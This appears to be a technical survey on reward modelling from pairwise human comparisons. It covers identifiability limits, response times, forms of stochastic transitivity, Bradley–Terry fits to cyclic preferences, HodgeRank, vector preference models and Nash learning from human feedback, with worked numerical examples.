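The true gap is the difference in value that a person would see after considering everything relevant. Attention, which is never negative, is how much the person notices that difference. The default covers influences unrelated to the true gap, such as the order of the replies or a familiar format. If attention and the default are both zero, people choose at random, and their answers carry no information about the true gap.

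Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, which means log-odds of 0.405. At least three explanations fit equally well:

| True gap | Attention | Default | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.405 |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.605 | 0.405 |

In the last row, B is the better reply. Collecting more answers makes the 60% estimate more precise but does not help us choose between the rows. Xing proves that, for any choice probabilities other than 0 and 1 and any true values, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the probabilities exactly. If we rule out defaults, we can tell from the answers which item in each compared pair is better, but not by how much.

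The result depends on letting attention and defaults vary freely from pair to pair. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, attention only changes the unit of the learned number. But attention probably varies, since a spelling mistake is easier to spot than a wrong dose.

Low attention also increases the number of answers needed when the direction of a preference can be recovered. Xing shows that, with no defaults and known attention, the number needed to tell which item is better grows with 1/(attention × gap)². Being right 95% of the time takes at least four answers if attention times the gap is 1, and at least 325 if it is 0.1. Helping people notice the difference may therefore be cheaper than asking more people. This could be one reason why Skywork's reward models improved more when the people checking the labels had guidelines and search engines.

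### Response times

Another option is to record how long people take. People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are nearly equal. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a standard psychological account of this, the drift-diffusion model. Evidence builds up at a rate equal to the score gap g, plus random noise, until it reaches a threshold for A or for B. With the threshold set to 1,

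P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2g)) and average time = tanh(g) / g,

where tanh(g) is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as g increases from zero. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a different unit. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(g), so

g = average choice / average time.

Response times could solve the problem of unanimous answers. At a gap of 3, people choose A 99.8% of the time, and at a gap of 6, more than 99.99% of the time. It would take thousands of answers to tell these gaps apart from choices alone, but the average response time halves, from 0.33 to 0.17 units. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for a linear scoring model, the error from using choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the scores, while their method avoids this. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds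 that response times add most when preferences are strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that choices alone are not always enough to identify the reward of a person new to the system, but that adding response times can make this possible under the same drift-diffusion model.

In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the gap, and the response time carried 0.035 bits. Even the response time carried so little information that one would have to average over many answers. Judging angles is also much simpler than judging essays, where an answer may be slow just because the text is long.

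Kaufmann and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by comparing response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those by one person on texts of similar length. Their method trains the model to give larger gaps to the faster choices. In simulations, it matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% of the data. But response times did not help on MultiPref, a real dataset of judgements on chatbot replies. One likely reason is that the recorded times included answering other questions and writing justifications.

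The same method worked better on MultiPref when it used the level of agreement among the four people who judged each pair. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training, although it used four judgements per pair instead of one. Using people's own ratings of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

Neither agreement nor speed would distinguish the spelling slip from the dangerous advice. Agreement largely measures how often people choose one reply over the other, which is high in both cases. Speed depends on how easily people notice a difference, and they may well spot the slip faster.

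## What consistency a single score requires

Scores are ordinary numbers, so the gap between items A and C always equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Human judgements need not add up like this. Scores that only put items in order require much less consistency from those judgements than scores that predict how often people choose one item over another.

### Completeness and transitivity

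The weakest requirement is completeness, the ability to compare any two options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where they face a severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedoms. The options are so different in kind that the person may be unable to rank them. The paper calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments in which people's preferences were incomplete.

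A third option shows how a preferential gap differs from a tie. Suppose the person could also stay and earn slightly more. If staying and moving were exactly equal, the person would now prefer to stay for the extra pay. Someone who could not rank the two would probably still be undecided. No single score can represent this indecision if equal scores are the only way to represent having no preference, because the better-paid version of staying would have to score higher than the original version, yet both would have to score the same as moving. Two scores would work, one for freedom and one for security, with a preference only when an option is at least as good on both and better on one.

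Comparison data can easily lose the distinction between replies a person considers equally good and replies they cannot rank. Christiano and colleagues dropped the pairs that people declined to compare, but many questionnaires don't let people decline. Sankaran and colleagues note that a forced choice without an "I don't know" option makes indifference hard to identify. A person who cannot rank two replies may call them a tie or pick one at random, which averages out to a tie over many answers. Either way, the loss pulls the two scores together, as if the replies were equally good. Dropping the pair avoids this false label, but the trained model still compares the replies because it scores both.

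A single score also requires transitivity, which rules out preference cycles. For a finite list of options, completeness and transitivity together are enough for a utility function to exist. One such function scores each option by the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, tea gets 3, coffee 2 and milk 1. Any option that someone prefers to coffee must, by transitivity, be at least as good as everything coffee is at least as good as. Its score also includes the option itself, which coffee's score leaves out, so its score is higher.

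### Transitivity when choices vary

Because people's answers vary, we have to restate transitivity in terms of how often they choose each item, which we can do in several ways. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 60% of the time. The table shows how often they must then choose A over C under each version.

| Condition | A over C | What scores can then represent |
|---|---|---|
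| Weak stochastic transitivity | At least 50% | Which item the majority chooses |
| Moderate stochastic transitivity | At least 60% | The majority's choice, with some pairs harder to compare than others |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | At least 90% | Choice frequencies, through some formula |
| Bradley–Terry | Exactly 93.1% | Choice frequencies, with score gaps equal to log-odds |

Weak stochastic transitivity only requires majorities to be transitive. If people choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. Si (2026) shows in *Is Complexity the Problem?* how three people with sensible preferences can break this rule as a group. One ranks the items A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two choose A over B and two choose B over C, but only one chooses A over C.

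*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* explains that a utility function can agree with every majority if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences under exactly the same condition. When every pair has a clear majority, it is enough to check groups of three. Suppose majorities choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over A. If most people choose C over A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If most choose A over C, then A, C and D do. Repeating this argument reduces any longer cycle to a cycle of three.

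If people choose A over B and B over C more than half the time, moderate stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least as often as the lower of those two rates. Suppose they choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 60%. The majority preferences are transitive, but the condition fails because 60% is less than 90%.

One possible reason is that A and C are hard to compare. In Si's example, two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different brands, operating systems and processing speeds are not. We can model this by letting the choice depend on the score gap divided by the difficulty of the pair. (Difficulty is then the inverse of attention in Xing's model.) Weak transitivity allows any difficulties. The moderate condition makes them behave like distances, so the difficulty of comparing A and C is at most the difficulty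 of comparing A and B plus that of comparing B and C.

The 60% in the example is too low for that. With the logistic formula, the score gap divided by the difficulty is 2.20 for a 90% choice and 0.41 for a 60% choice. If the difficulty is 1 for both A versus B and B versus C, the score gap between A and C is 4.39. A 60% choice between A and C would then require a difficulty of about 10.8, but the limit is 2.

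If people usually choose A over B and B over C, strong stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Si reports an experiment with snacks that violates this condition. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time and M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, so they should have chosen KitKat over Fruit Snacks at least 84% of the time, but they did so only 61% of the time. Differences in taste between people could explain this even if each person is consistent.

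The strong condition follows whenever a choice depends only on the two items' scores and a higher score always helps. If A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A must beat C at least as often as B beats C and at least as often as A beats B. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* describes an equivalent rule: changing the opponent never reverses the order of two items. The snacks break this rule too. Fruit Snacks beat KitKat 39% of the time and M&M's beat it only 16% of the time, but M&M's win when people compare them directly with Fruit Snacks.

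### When log-odds must add up

In the table, the strong condition allows any probability from 90% to 100% for A over C. Bradley–Terry allows only 93.1%, because the odds of 9 to 1 for A over B and 1.5 to 1 for B over C multiply to 13.5 to 1 for A over C. Thurstone's model also allows only one value, 93.8%.

These two models belong to a family in which the chance of choosing one item over another depends only on the difference between their scores. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) shows that some patterns of choice satisfy the strong condition but are far from fitting any model in this family. One example uses four cars, numbered 1 to 4, which travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre and rank in the same order for comfort. Buyers always choose a car that travels at least 10 kilometres further per litre than the other.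 Otherwise, they usually choose the more comfortable one.

Suppose buyers choose car 1 over car 2 in 75% of cases and car 3 over car 4 in 62.5%. In any model based on score differences, the gap between 1 and 2 must then be larger than the gap between 3 and 4. Adding the gap between 2 and 3 to each shows that the gap between 1 and 3 must also be larger than the gap between 2 and 4. But buyers choose car 1 over car 3 in 87.5% of cases and car 2 over car 4 every time, because car 2 uses so much less fuel. These choices require the gap between 2 and 4 to be the larger one, so no set of scores can reproduce them, even though they put the cars in a clear order.

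For Bradley–Terry, the exact requirement is that log-odds add up along any path:

log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) = log-odds(A over C).

Reversing a comparison changes the sign of its log-odds, so this is equivalent to the log-odds summing to zero around the cycle from A to B to C and back to A. Xing proves that scores reproducing every log-odds value exist exactly when this sum is zero for every cycle in a connected comparison graph. To find the scores, give one item a score of 0 and work outwards, using the log-odds of each comparison as the gap to the next item. If all cycles sum to zero, every route to an item gives it the same score. Similarly, changing pounds into euros, then dollars, then back into pounds should return the original amount, apart from fees.

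Even a set of choices with a clear order can break this rule. Suppose people choose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% and A over C 65%. These figures satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But the log-odds of a 60% choice are 0.405, so the log-odds of A over C should be 0.811, which corresponds to a probability of 69.2%. The log-odds of a 65% choice are 0.619, so the sum around the cycle is 0.19 instead of zero.

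Individual answers can form a cycle even when the sum is zero. If each question is asked once, with the consistent figures of 60%, 60% and 69.2%, the chance that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.308, or about 11%. The chance of the reverse cycle is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.692, also about 11%. So three answers that follow Bradley–Terry exactly will form a cycle about 22% of the time. Hamilton and colleagues explain that the zero-sum condition is equivalent to the two cycles being equally likely. With 65% in place of 69.2%, their chances are 12.6% and 10.4%.

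Uneven attention can break the condition even when most people choose the better item in every pair. In an example from Xing, A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, but people notice the difference between B and C much more easily than the others. If attention is 0.4 for A and B, 2 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C, the log-odds are 0.4, 2 and 0.4, so people choose the better item 60%, 88% and 60% of the time. The log-odds for A over B and B over C add up to 2.4, but the log-odds for A over C are 0.4.

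Passing the test does not show that the scores measure what people value. If people favour concise replies regardless of content, each reply in effect gets a bonus for brevity. The differences between these bonuses cancel around any cycle, just as differences in value do. Xing points out that a single score can then fit the choices perfectly while mixing value with the brevity bonus.

According to *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), checking every group of three is enough when the data cover all pairs. If some pairs are missing, a longer cycle can be inconsistent even when every group of three is consistent. For example, people might compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and choose the first item in each pair 60% of the time. There is no group of three to check, yet the log-odds around the cycle sum to 1.62 instead of 0. If each prompt has only two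 replies, there are no cycles within a prompt, so the data cannot show whether people are consistent there.

### RankNet's combination formula

RankNet's targets are probabilities, so Burges and colleagues express the same condition in that form. If the target is P for A over B and Q for B over C, the target for A over C must be

PQ / (1 + 2PQ − P − Q).

The denominator equals PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q), which helps to explain the formula. Suppose we can compare A with C only by comparing each of them with B. If A beats B and B beats C, we count a win for A over C, which has probability PQ. If both results go the other way, we count a win for C, which has probability (1 − P)(1 − Q). We ignore any other pair of results. The formula gives A's share of the wins we count. Hamilton and colleagues credit this argument to a 1983 paper by Jech, who used it to compare teams in an incomplete tournament.

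When P and Q are both 0.6, the formula gives 0.36 / 0.52 = 0.692. When they are both 0.9, it gives 0.81 / 0.82 = 0.988. When they are both 0.5, it gives 0.5. Confidence grows quickly along a longer chain because each step multiplies the odds again.

| Each item over the next | Two steps apart | Five steps apart | Ten steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 88.4% | 98.3% |
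| 75% | 90% | 99.6% | 99.998% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.998% | Over 99.9999% |

This is a strong prediction. If readers prefer each of an essay's ten successive revisions to the version before it 60% of the time, they must prefer the last revision to the original 98.3% of the time.

Burges and colleagues also prove that if you put the items in any order, not necessarily from best to worst, and choose any target for each neighbouring pair, exactly one consistent target exists for every other pair. The proof converts the targets into log-odds, which must equal score gaps. The gap between two items further apart is the sum of the neighbouring gaps between them, and converting that sum back gives the target probability. Adding the gaps along any other sequence of pairs linking the two items gives the same answer because the intermediate scores cancel.

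For example, let the targets be 0.6 for A over B, 0.7 for B over C and 0.4 for C over D. The odds are 3/2, 7/3 and 2/3. Multiplying them gives odds of 7/3 for A over D, which is a probability of 0.7. In the same way, A over C must be 0.778 and B over D must be 0.609. For a list of 1,000 items, only 999 of the 499,500 targets can be chosen freely.

The theorem as Burges and colleagues state it allows targets of 0 and 1, but the formula can break down there. If A and C both always beat B, it gives 0/0, which makes sense because A and C could be in either order. The theorem holds for probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) handles choices with probability 0 or 1 by sorting items into tiers. An item in a higher tier always beats one in a lower tier, and the Bradley–Terry odds apply within each tier.

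All these requirements apply to the model, and RankNet's training algorithm does not require the training data to meet them. Burges and colleagues say that the training pairs can be incomplete or even inconsistent. The algorithm can train on A over B, B over C and C over A, because it sums a separate loss for each pair. It can also train on target probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.65. The trained scores always imply consistent probabilities, which cannot match all three targets, so training produces a compromise between them.

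### Drawing winners and losers separately

Pukdee and colleagues ask what kind of dataset would fit Bradley–Terry, without starting from how people make choices. They treat each record as a prompt with a winning reply and a losing reply, and prove that the data fit the model exactly if, for any given prompt, the winner and loser are independent draws from two distributions.

To see why, let p₊(A) be the probability of drawing A as the winner and p₋(A) the probability of drawing it as the loser. Among the records that contain both A and B, the odds that A is the winner are

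p₊(A) × p₋(B) / (p₊(B) × p₋(A)).

This equals p₊(A)/p₋(A) divided by p₊(B)/p₋(B), which is Bradley and Terry's formula with p₊/p₋ as each reply's worth and log(p₊/p₋) as its score. For example, if the chances of drawing A, B and C are 50%, 30% and 20% as the winner, and 20%, 30% and 50% as the loser, their worths are 2.5, 1 and 0.4. The odds are then 2.5 to 1 for both A over B and B over C, and 6.25 to 1 for A over C, as the path condition requires.

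A developer can therefore guarantee a good fit by taking winners from a strong language model and losers from a weak one. But the score then measures how much more likely the strong model is to write a reply than the weak model is. It matches human judgement only as far as people prefer what the strong model tends to write.

Conversely, any set of choice probabilities that fits Bradley–Terry could have come from independent draws. To construct such a dataset, Pukdee and colleagues choose any distribution for the losers that gives every reply a nonzero probability. To get the distribution for the winners, they multiply each of these probabilities by exp(score) and rescale the results to add up to 1.

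Independence between the winning and losing replies is sufficient for a good fit, but not necessary. Normally, a language model writes two replies and a person picks one. Even if the person follows Bradley–Terry exactly, the winner and loser are not independent. When the loser is excellent, the winner is likely to be excellent too, because the person preferred it to an excellent reply.

Pukdee and colleagues suggest treating strong violations of independence as a warning sign of a bad fit. One example is a dataset in which each winner is an edited version of the loser, so the two replies share most of their text. Given how ordinary comparisons arise, such a violation does not prove that the fit is bad. Standard tests of independence work in simple settings but may be hard to apply to something as complex as text.

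## What training returns when judgements conflict

Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Equal scores minimize the Bradley–Terry loss for this cycle. With equal scores, the model predicts 50% for every pair. People choose A over B more often than that, which pushes A's score up with a strength of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. They also choose C over A more often than that, which pushes A's score down by the same amount. The pushes on B and C cancel in the same way, so no score moves.

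The model therefore gives all three items the same score and predicts one half everywhere. It would do the same if people chose at random, so we can't tell a cycle from indifference by the scores alone. The model's average loss is 1 bit per comparison, the same as for a fair coin toss, while a model that predicted the true rates would have a loss of 0.918 bits. The difference of 0.082 bits comes from giving each item a single score, and collecting more answers does not reduce it.

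### The closest fit

Pukdee and colleagues prove a general rule about what training finds. The loss has two parts. One comes from the randomness in people's answers, which no model can remove. The other is an average over pairs of

p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

where p is the share of people who choose the first item and q is the model's prediction. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal and grows as they move apart. For p = 2/3 and q = 1/2, it equals the 0.082 bits above. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data. Training thus looks for the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones, weighted by how often people compared each pair.

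Pukdee and colleagues checked this with artificial data. They altered a set of choice probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, but kept the closest set of scores the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came about as close to that set as they did with the unaltered data. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the unaltered data.

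Because of the weighting, the choice of pairs can determine the ranking. The table shows the fitted scores for the cycle above, with the lowest score set to zero.

| Which pairs people compare most | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equally often | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B and B with C, ten times as often as C with A | 1.03 | 0.52 | 0 |
| C with A, ten times as often as each other pair | 0 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

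The last two rows rank the items in opposite orders, although people's preferences are the same in both. In the second row, the model predicts that people choose A over C 74% of the time, but they do so 33% of the time.

The pairs used to train a reward model usually come from a language model, so the kinds of reply it writes most often have the most influence on the compromise. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) give this dependence as one reason to avoid reward models. The dependence matters less if people's choices nearly fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they fit exactly and the network is flexible enough, unlimited data give the same score differences no matter how often people compare each pair, as long as the comparisons connect all the items.

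### The Hodge decomposition

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* shows how to separate the part of the log-odds that scores can represent from the part they cannot. The method, called HodgeRank in the 2011 version, treats the log-odds as flows along the links of the comparison graph and splits them in two. In the first part, each flow runs from the higher-scoring item to the lower-scoring one and equals the gap between their scores. The second part, the cyclic component, runs around cycles, so as much flows into each item as out of it. Every set of log-odds splits this way, and the split is unique once we choose a weight for each pair.

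To find the scores, we minimise the sum over all compared pairs of

weight × (s_A − s_B − log-odds of A over B)²,

where the weight is the number of times people compared A with B. This is ordinary least squares, which a computer can solve quickly even for many items. Whatever the score gaps leave over is the cyclic component.

If people compare every pair equally often, the solution gives each item a score equal to the sum of its log-odds against all the others, divided by the number of items. In the pure cycle, A has log-odds of 0.69 against B and −0.69 against C, which sum to zero. B's and C's log-odds also sum to zero, so all three scores are zero and the log-odds are entirely cyclic.

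The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the whole, as in Pythagoras' theorem, so we can calculate what share of the log-odds is cyclic. Xing shows that when choices are fairly close to even, using a single score adds about one eighth of the average squared cyclic component to the training loss. For the pure cycle, this gives 0.69² / 8 = 0.060 in natural logarithms, or 0.087 bits, close to the true increase of 0.082 bits.

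The cyclic component can also show where a ranking is unreliable. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* separates cycles of three from longer loops that contain no inconsistent group of three. In its example, many gourmets compare hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas with each other and with caviar, foie gras and truffles. They may have no consistent order within either group, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The inconsistencies are mostly cycles of three, so the ranking of the two groups can be trusted even though the order within each cannot.

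In real data, some of the cyclic component comes from chance, because log-odds estimated from a limited number of answers rarely add up exactly. In *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) therefore assume that the cyclic component is small unless the data clearly indicate otherwise. Their method also estimates the uncertainty in each component. They applied it to animal dominance records, where a win is the outcome of an encounter rather than a judgement.

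### When the favourite comes second

A cyclic component can distort a ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In Xing's example of uneven attention from the previous section, A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose the better item in every pair. The general form of this example has log-odds of ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number.

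If people compare the three pairs equally often, the least-squares scores are

A: (ε + ε) / 3 = 2/3 ε

B: (−ε + 5ε) / 3 = 4/3 ε

C: (−ε − 5ε) / 3 = −2ε.

Adding 2ε to each score gives 0 for C, 8/3 ε for A and 10/3 ε for B. B therefore ranks above A, although the majority prefers A to both B and C.

| Pair | Log-odds | Score gap | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | −2/3 ε | 5/3 ε |
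| B over C | 5ε | 10/3 ε | 5/3 ε |
| C over A | −ε | −8/3 ε | 5/3 ε |

The log-odds around the cycle sum to 5ε instead of zero, and the decomposition spreads this equally over the three pairs.

Xing proves that Bradley–Terry training gives nearly the same scores as least squares when ε is small, and the ranking remains wrong for larger ε. At ε = 0.4, which gives the choice rates in the previous section, training produces scores of 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The model predicts that 47% of people choose A over B, but 60% do.

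Training stops changing an item's score only when the item's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If people compare every pair equally often, an item with a higher score also has more predicted wins, so training ranks the items by their average win rate. A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% against A and 88% against C, an average of 64%. A developer who used the scores to pick the best of the three replies would therefore return B, even though most people prefer A to B.

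The choice of pairs matters here too. For small ε, A ranks first if people compare B with C less than a third as often as each other pair, because B's easy wins against C then count for less.

Least squares and training can also rank items in different orders. Okahara and colleagues point out that even a balanced design does not guarantee that a Bradley–Terry fit to win-loss data recovers the score part of the log-odds. For instance, people might choose Y over X 73% of the time, X over Z 99% and Y over Z 82%. X's log-odds sum to 3.6 and Y's to 2.5, so least squares puts X first. But Y wins 78% of its comparisons on average and X only 63%, so training puts Y first. The orders differ because a win rate of 99% rather than 82% greatly increases the log-odds but adds relatively few wins.

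### Levelling a cycle or breaking it

In a toy experiment, a neural network learned scores for a list of items from comparisons generated by a program. When the program answered consistently, the scores put the items in the right order with roughly equal gaps. The network still recovered the order when 10% of the choices were random. When the program's preferences contained a loop, the scores still approximated the order reasonably well, but they were closer together near the loop.

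Conflicting judgements can give items close scores even when the items are not similar in value. For example, a person who firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would produce three equal scores. Inferring similar value from close scores is reasonable if the conflict came from mistakes, because people tend to confuse items that are close in value. The wider gaps elsewhere in the list may be partly due to the length of training, since gaps keep growing where the answers are unanimous.

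There is more than one way to remove a cycle. Suppose someone prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. The Hodge decomposition treats the three flavours as equally good. Another method is to find the order that reverses the fewest judgements. Here, three different orders each reverse only one judgement, and nothing in the judgements favours one order over another.

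Choosing the order that reverses the fewest judgements works better in Xing's example. It gives A, B, C, which agrees with every majority. Least squares gives a different order because it also fits the size of the log-odds.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Ten items have about 3.6 million possible orders, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Some methods are faster than trying every order, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The HodgeRank paper presents its method's speed as an obvious advantage over this approach.

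Both methods treat the inconsistency as something to remove, which may not be right. A person who judges by several criteria may have cyclic preferences without making a mistake. If so, an AI system that acts on smoothed scores acts on preferences the person does not have. The system could instead point out the conflict and ask the person to resolve it, though this would be impractical for the many thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model.

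### Networks that judge pairs

Another option is to replace the single score with a language model that takes a prompt and two replies together and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model prompted to pick the preferred reply, then training it further on human comparisons. Because the model makes a separate prediction for each pair, it can represent a cycle.

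Burges and colleagues rejected this design for web search because judging every pair takes too many runs of the network. The order in which the network reads the replies also affects its prediction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that shuffling the replies during training reduces this effect, but the predictions remain highly asymmetric. One could run every pair in both orders and average the results, but this doubles the computation.

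### A vector for each reply

Zhang and colleagues propose a general preference model, which runs once per reply but returns a list of numbers, or vector, instead of a single score. In the simplest version, each reply has two numbers, x and y, and the log-odds of A over B are

x_A × y_B − y_A × x_B.

Swapping A and B changes only the sign, so the order of the replies has no effect on the prediction.

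We can picture each vector as an arrow from the centre of a circle. A beats B if B's arrow lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A's, so three arrows spaced a third of a turn apart form a cycle. If each has a length of 0.895, the log-odds are 0.69 for every pair, which reproduces the cycle at the start of this section. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which y is 1 for every reply, and the formula becomes x_A − x_B, the difference of two scores. With enough numbers per reply, the general model can reproduce any set of log-odds for a finite list of replies.

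To test this, Zhang and colleagues built artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which replies have separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. The general preference model predicted 100% of these comparisons correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63%. A single score per reply can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the Bradley–Terry models could not have done much better. The test shows that the vectors can represent cycles, but it is not evidence that people have such preferences, because the researchers created the cycles by switching criteria between comparisons.

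They also trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 ordinary comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. Replacing the single score with a vector raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter language model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures are for the vector length that worked best, but every length they tried beat the single score. RewardBench does not test for cycles, so the improvement could have come from extra flexibility in the network.

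Zhang and colleagues got mixed results when they used the preference models to train a language model. At each step, a reply's reward was its average log-odds of beating other replies from the current language model. This average is a single number, but it changes as the language model changes. If the language model mostly writes A, C gets a high reward because it beats A. The table shows the results after three rounds, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the replies against its own.

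| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| Vectors, 2 billion parameters | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Single score, 8 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| Vectors, 8 billion parameters | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The vector models led to more wins but also to longer replies, which AI judges tend to favour. After adjustment for length, the single-score models were ahead at both sizes. Zhang and colleagues found the same with another training method.

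### Nash learning from human feedback

When a model allows cycles, there may be no best reply. In the pure cycle, every reply has a rival that people prefer two times in three. Munos and colleagues therefore look for the best policy, which assigns a probability to each reply. They score one policy against another by the probability that a person prefers a reply drawn from the first to a reply drawn from the second. The best policy is the one whose lowest score against any opponent is highest.

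A policy scores one half against a copy of itself, so no policy can guarantee more. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that some policy guarantees one half, so no other policy beats it on average. If both sides play this policy, neither can gain by changing its own strategy. This is called a Nash equilibrium.

For the pure cycle, the solution is to choose each reply with probability one third. Against an opponent that always gives A, our policy ties when it also gives A, wins a third of the time with B and wins two thirds of the time with C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is one half, and the same holds against B and C.

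When one reply beats every other by majority, Nash learning's solution is to give that reply every time. In Xing's example, it therefore returns A, whereas Bradley–Terry training ranks B first. Liu and colleagues extend this result to a group of replies in which each member beats every reply outside the group. The policy then gives only replies from the group.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) connects the approach to maximal lotteries, a voting method that picks a winner at random with carefully chosen probabilities. Using a lottery avoids breaking a cycle arbitrarily.

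The results are less intuitive when the cycle is uneven. Suppose people choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 60%. A has the best average win rate, at 65%, and Bradley–Terry training ranks it first if people compare every pair equally often. The Nash policy returns C two thirds of the time, and A and B one sixth of the time each. C wins only half of its comparisons on average, but it beats A, and returning A more often would let an opponent gain by always returning C. B is returned as often as A despite winning just 35% of its comparisons. Whether the Nash policy is better than always returning A depends on whether guarding against the toughest opponent is the right goal.

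Munos and colleagues argue that the Nash policy is less sensitive to small changes in people's preferences. Their example starts from the pure cycle. If the rates shift to 66% for A over B and 67% for both B over C and C over A, B has the highest score by a tiny margin, so a system that maximises the score always gives B. A slight shift the other way makes it always give A. The Nash policy gives A and B 34% of the time each and C 32%, and these shares change gradually as the rates change. In practice, the usual penalty for drifting from the original language model would also prevent such a sudden switch.

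To find the policy, Munos and colleagues have the current language model write one reply and a second version of the model write another. The reward is the preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the first reply. In their main method, the second version is a blend of the current language model and the original one. Each update needs only one judgement of a pair, so the method avoids judging every pair. They prove that the method converges when the policy is a simple table of probabilities, but the proof does not cover large neural networks. They also trained several language models to summarise text and compared them with one trained on an ordinary reward model, using another language model, PaLM 2 Large, as the judge. They described the approach as promising.

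Nash learning does not recover what people would prefer on reflection. Xing points out that it can reproduce the observed choices without revealing the values behind them. If most people overlook an error and choose the worse reply, the preference model learns to favour that reply, and so does the policy.

### Separating scores from cycles

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives each item a score and a vector. The log-odds that A is preferred to B are the difference between their scores plus a cyclic term computed from their vectors as in the general preference model.

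They wanted to correct a weakness of using vectors alone. With two numbers per reply, each reply is an arrow that can beat only the arrows within half a turn anticlockwise of it. Three arrows that form a cycle surround the centre of the circle, so no fourth arrow can beat all three. Two numbers per reply therefore cannot represent a dataset in which three replies form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. Longer vectors help, but Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed length, there are still cycles for which no reply can beat every member. With a separate score, the model can represent the fourth reply's advantage by giving it a high score.

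They tested this on artificial data, again built from UltraFeedback, in which three replies form a cycle and a fourth is preferred to all of them. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned to recognise the best reply, which appears in half of the pairs, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model finished the first stage faster and ended up more accurate than a general preference model with four numbers per reply. A general preference model with two numbers per reply failed to learn the cycle.

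The advantage was much smaller on RewardBench 2, which does not use artificial cycles.

| Language model | Single score | Vectors, best version | Score and vectors, best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

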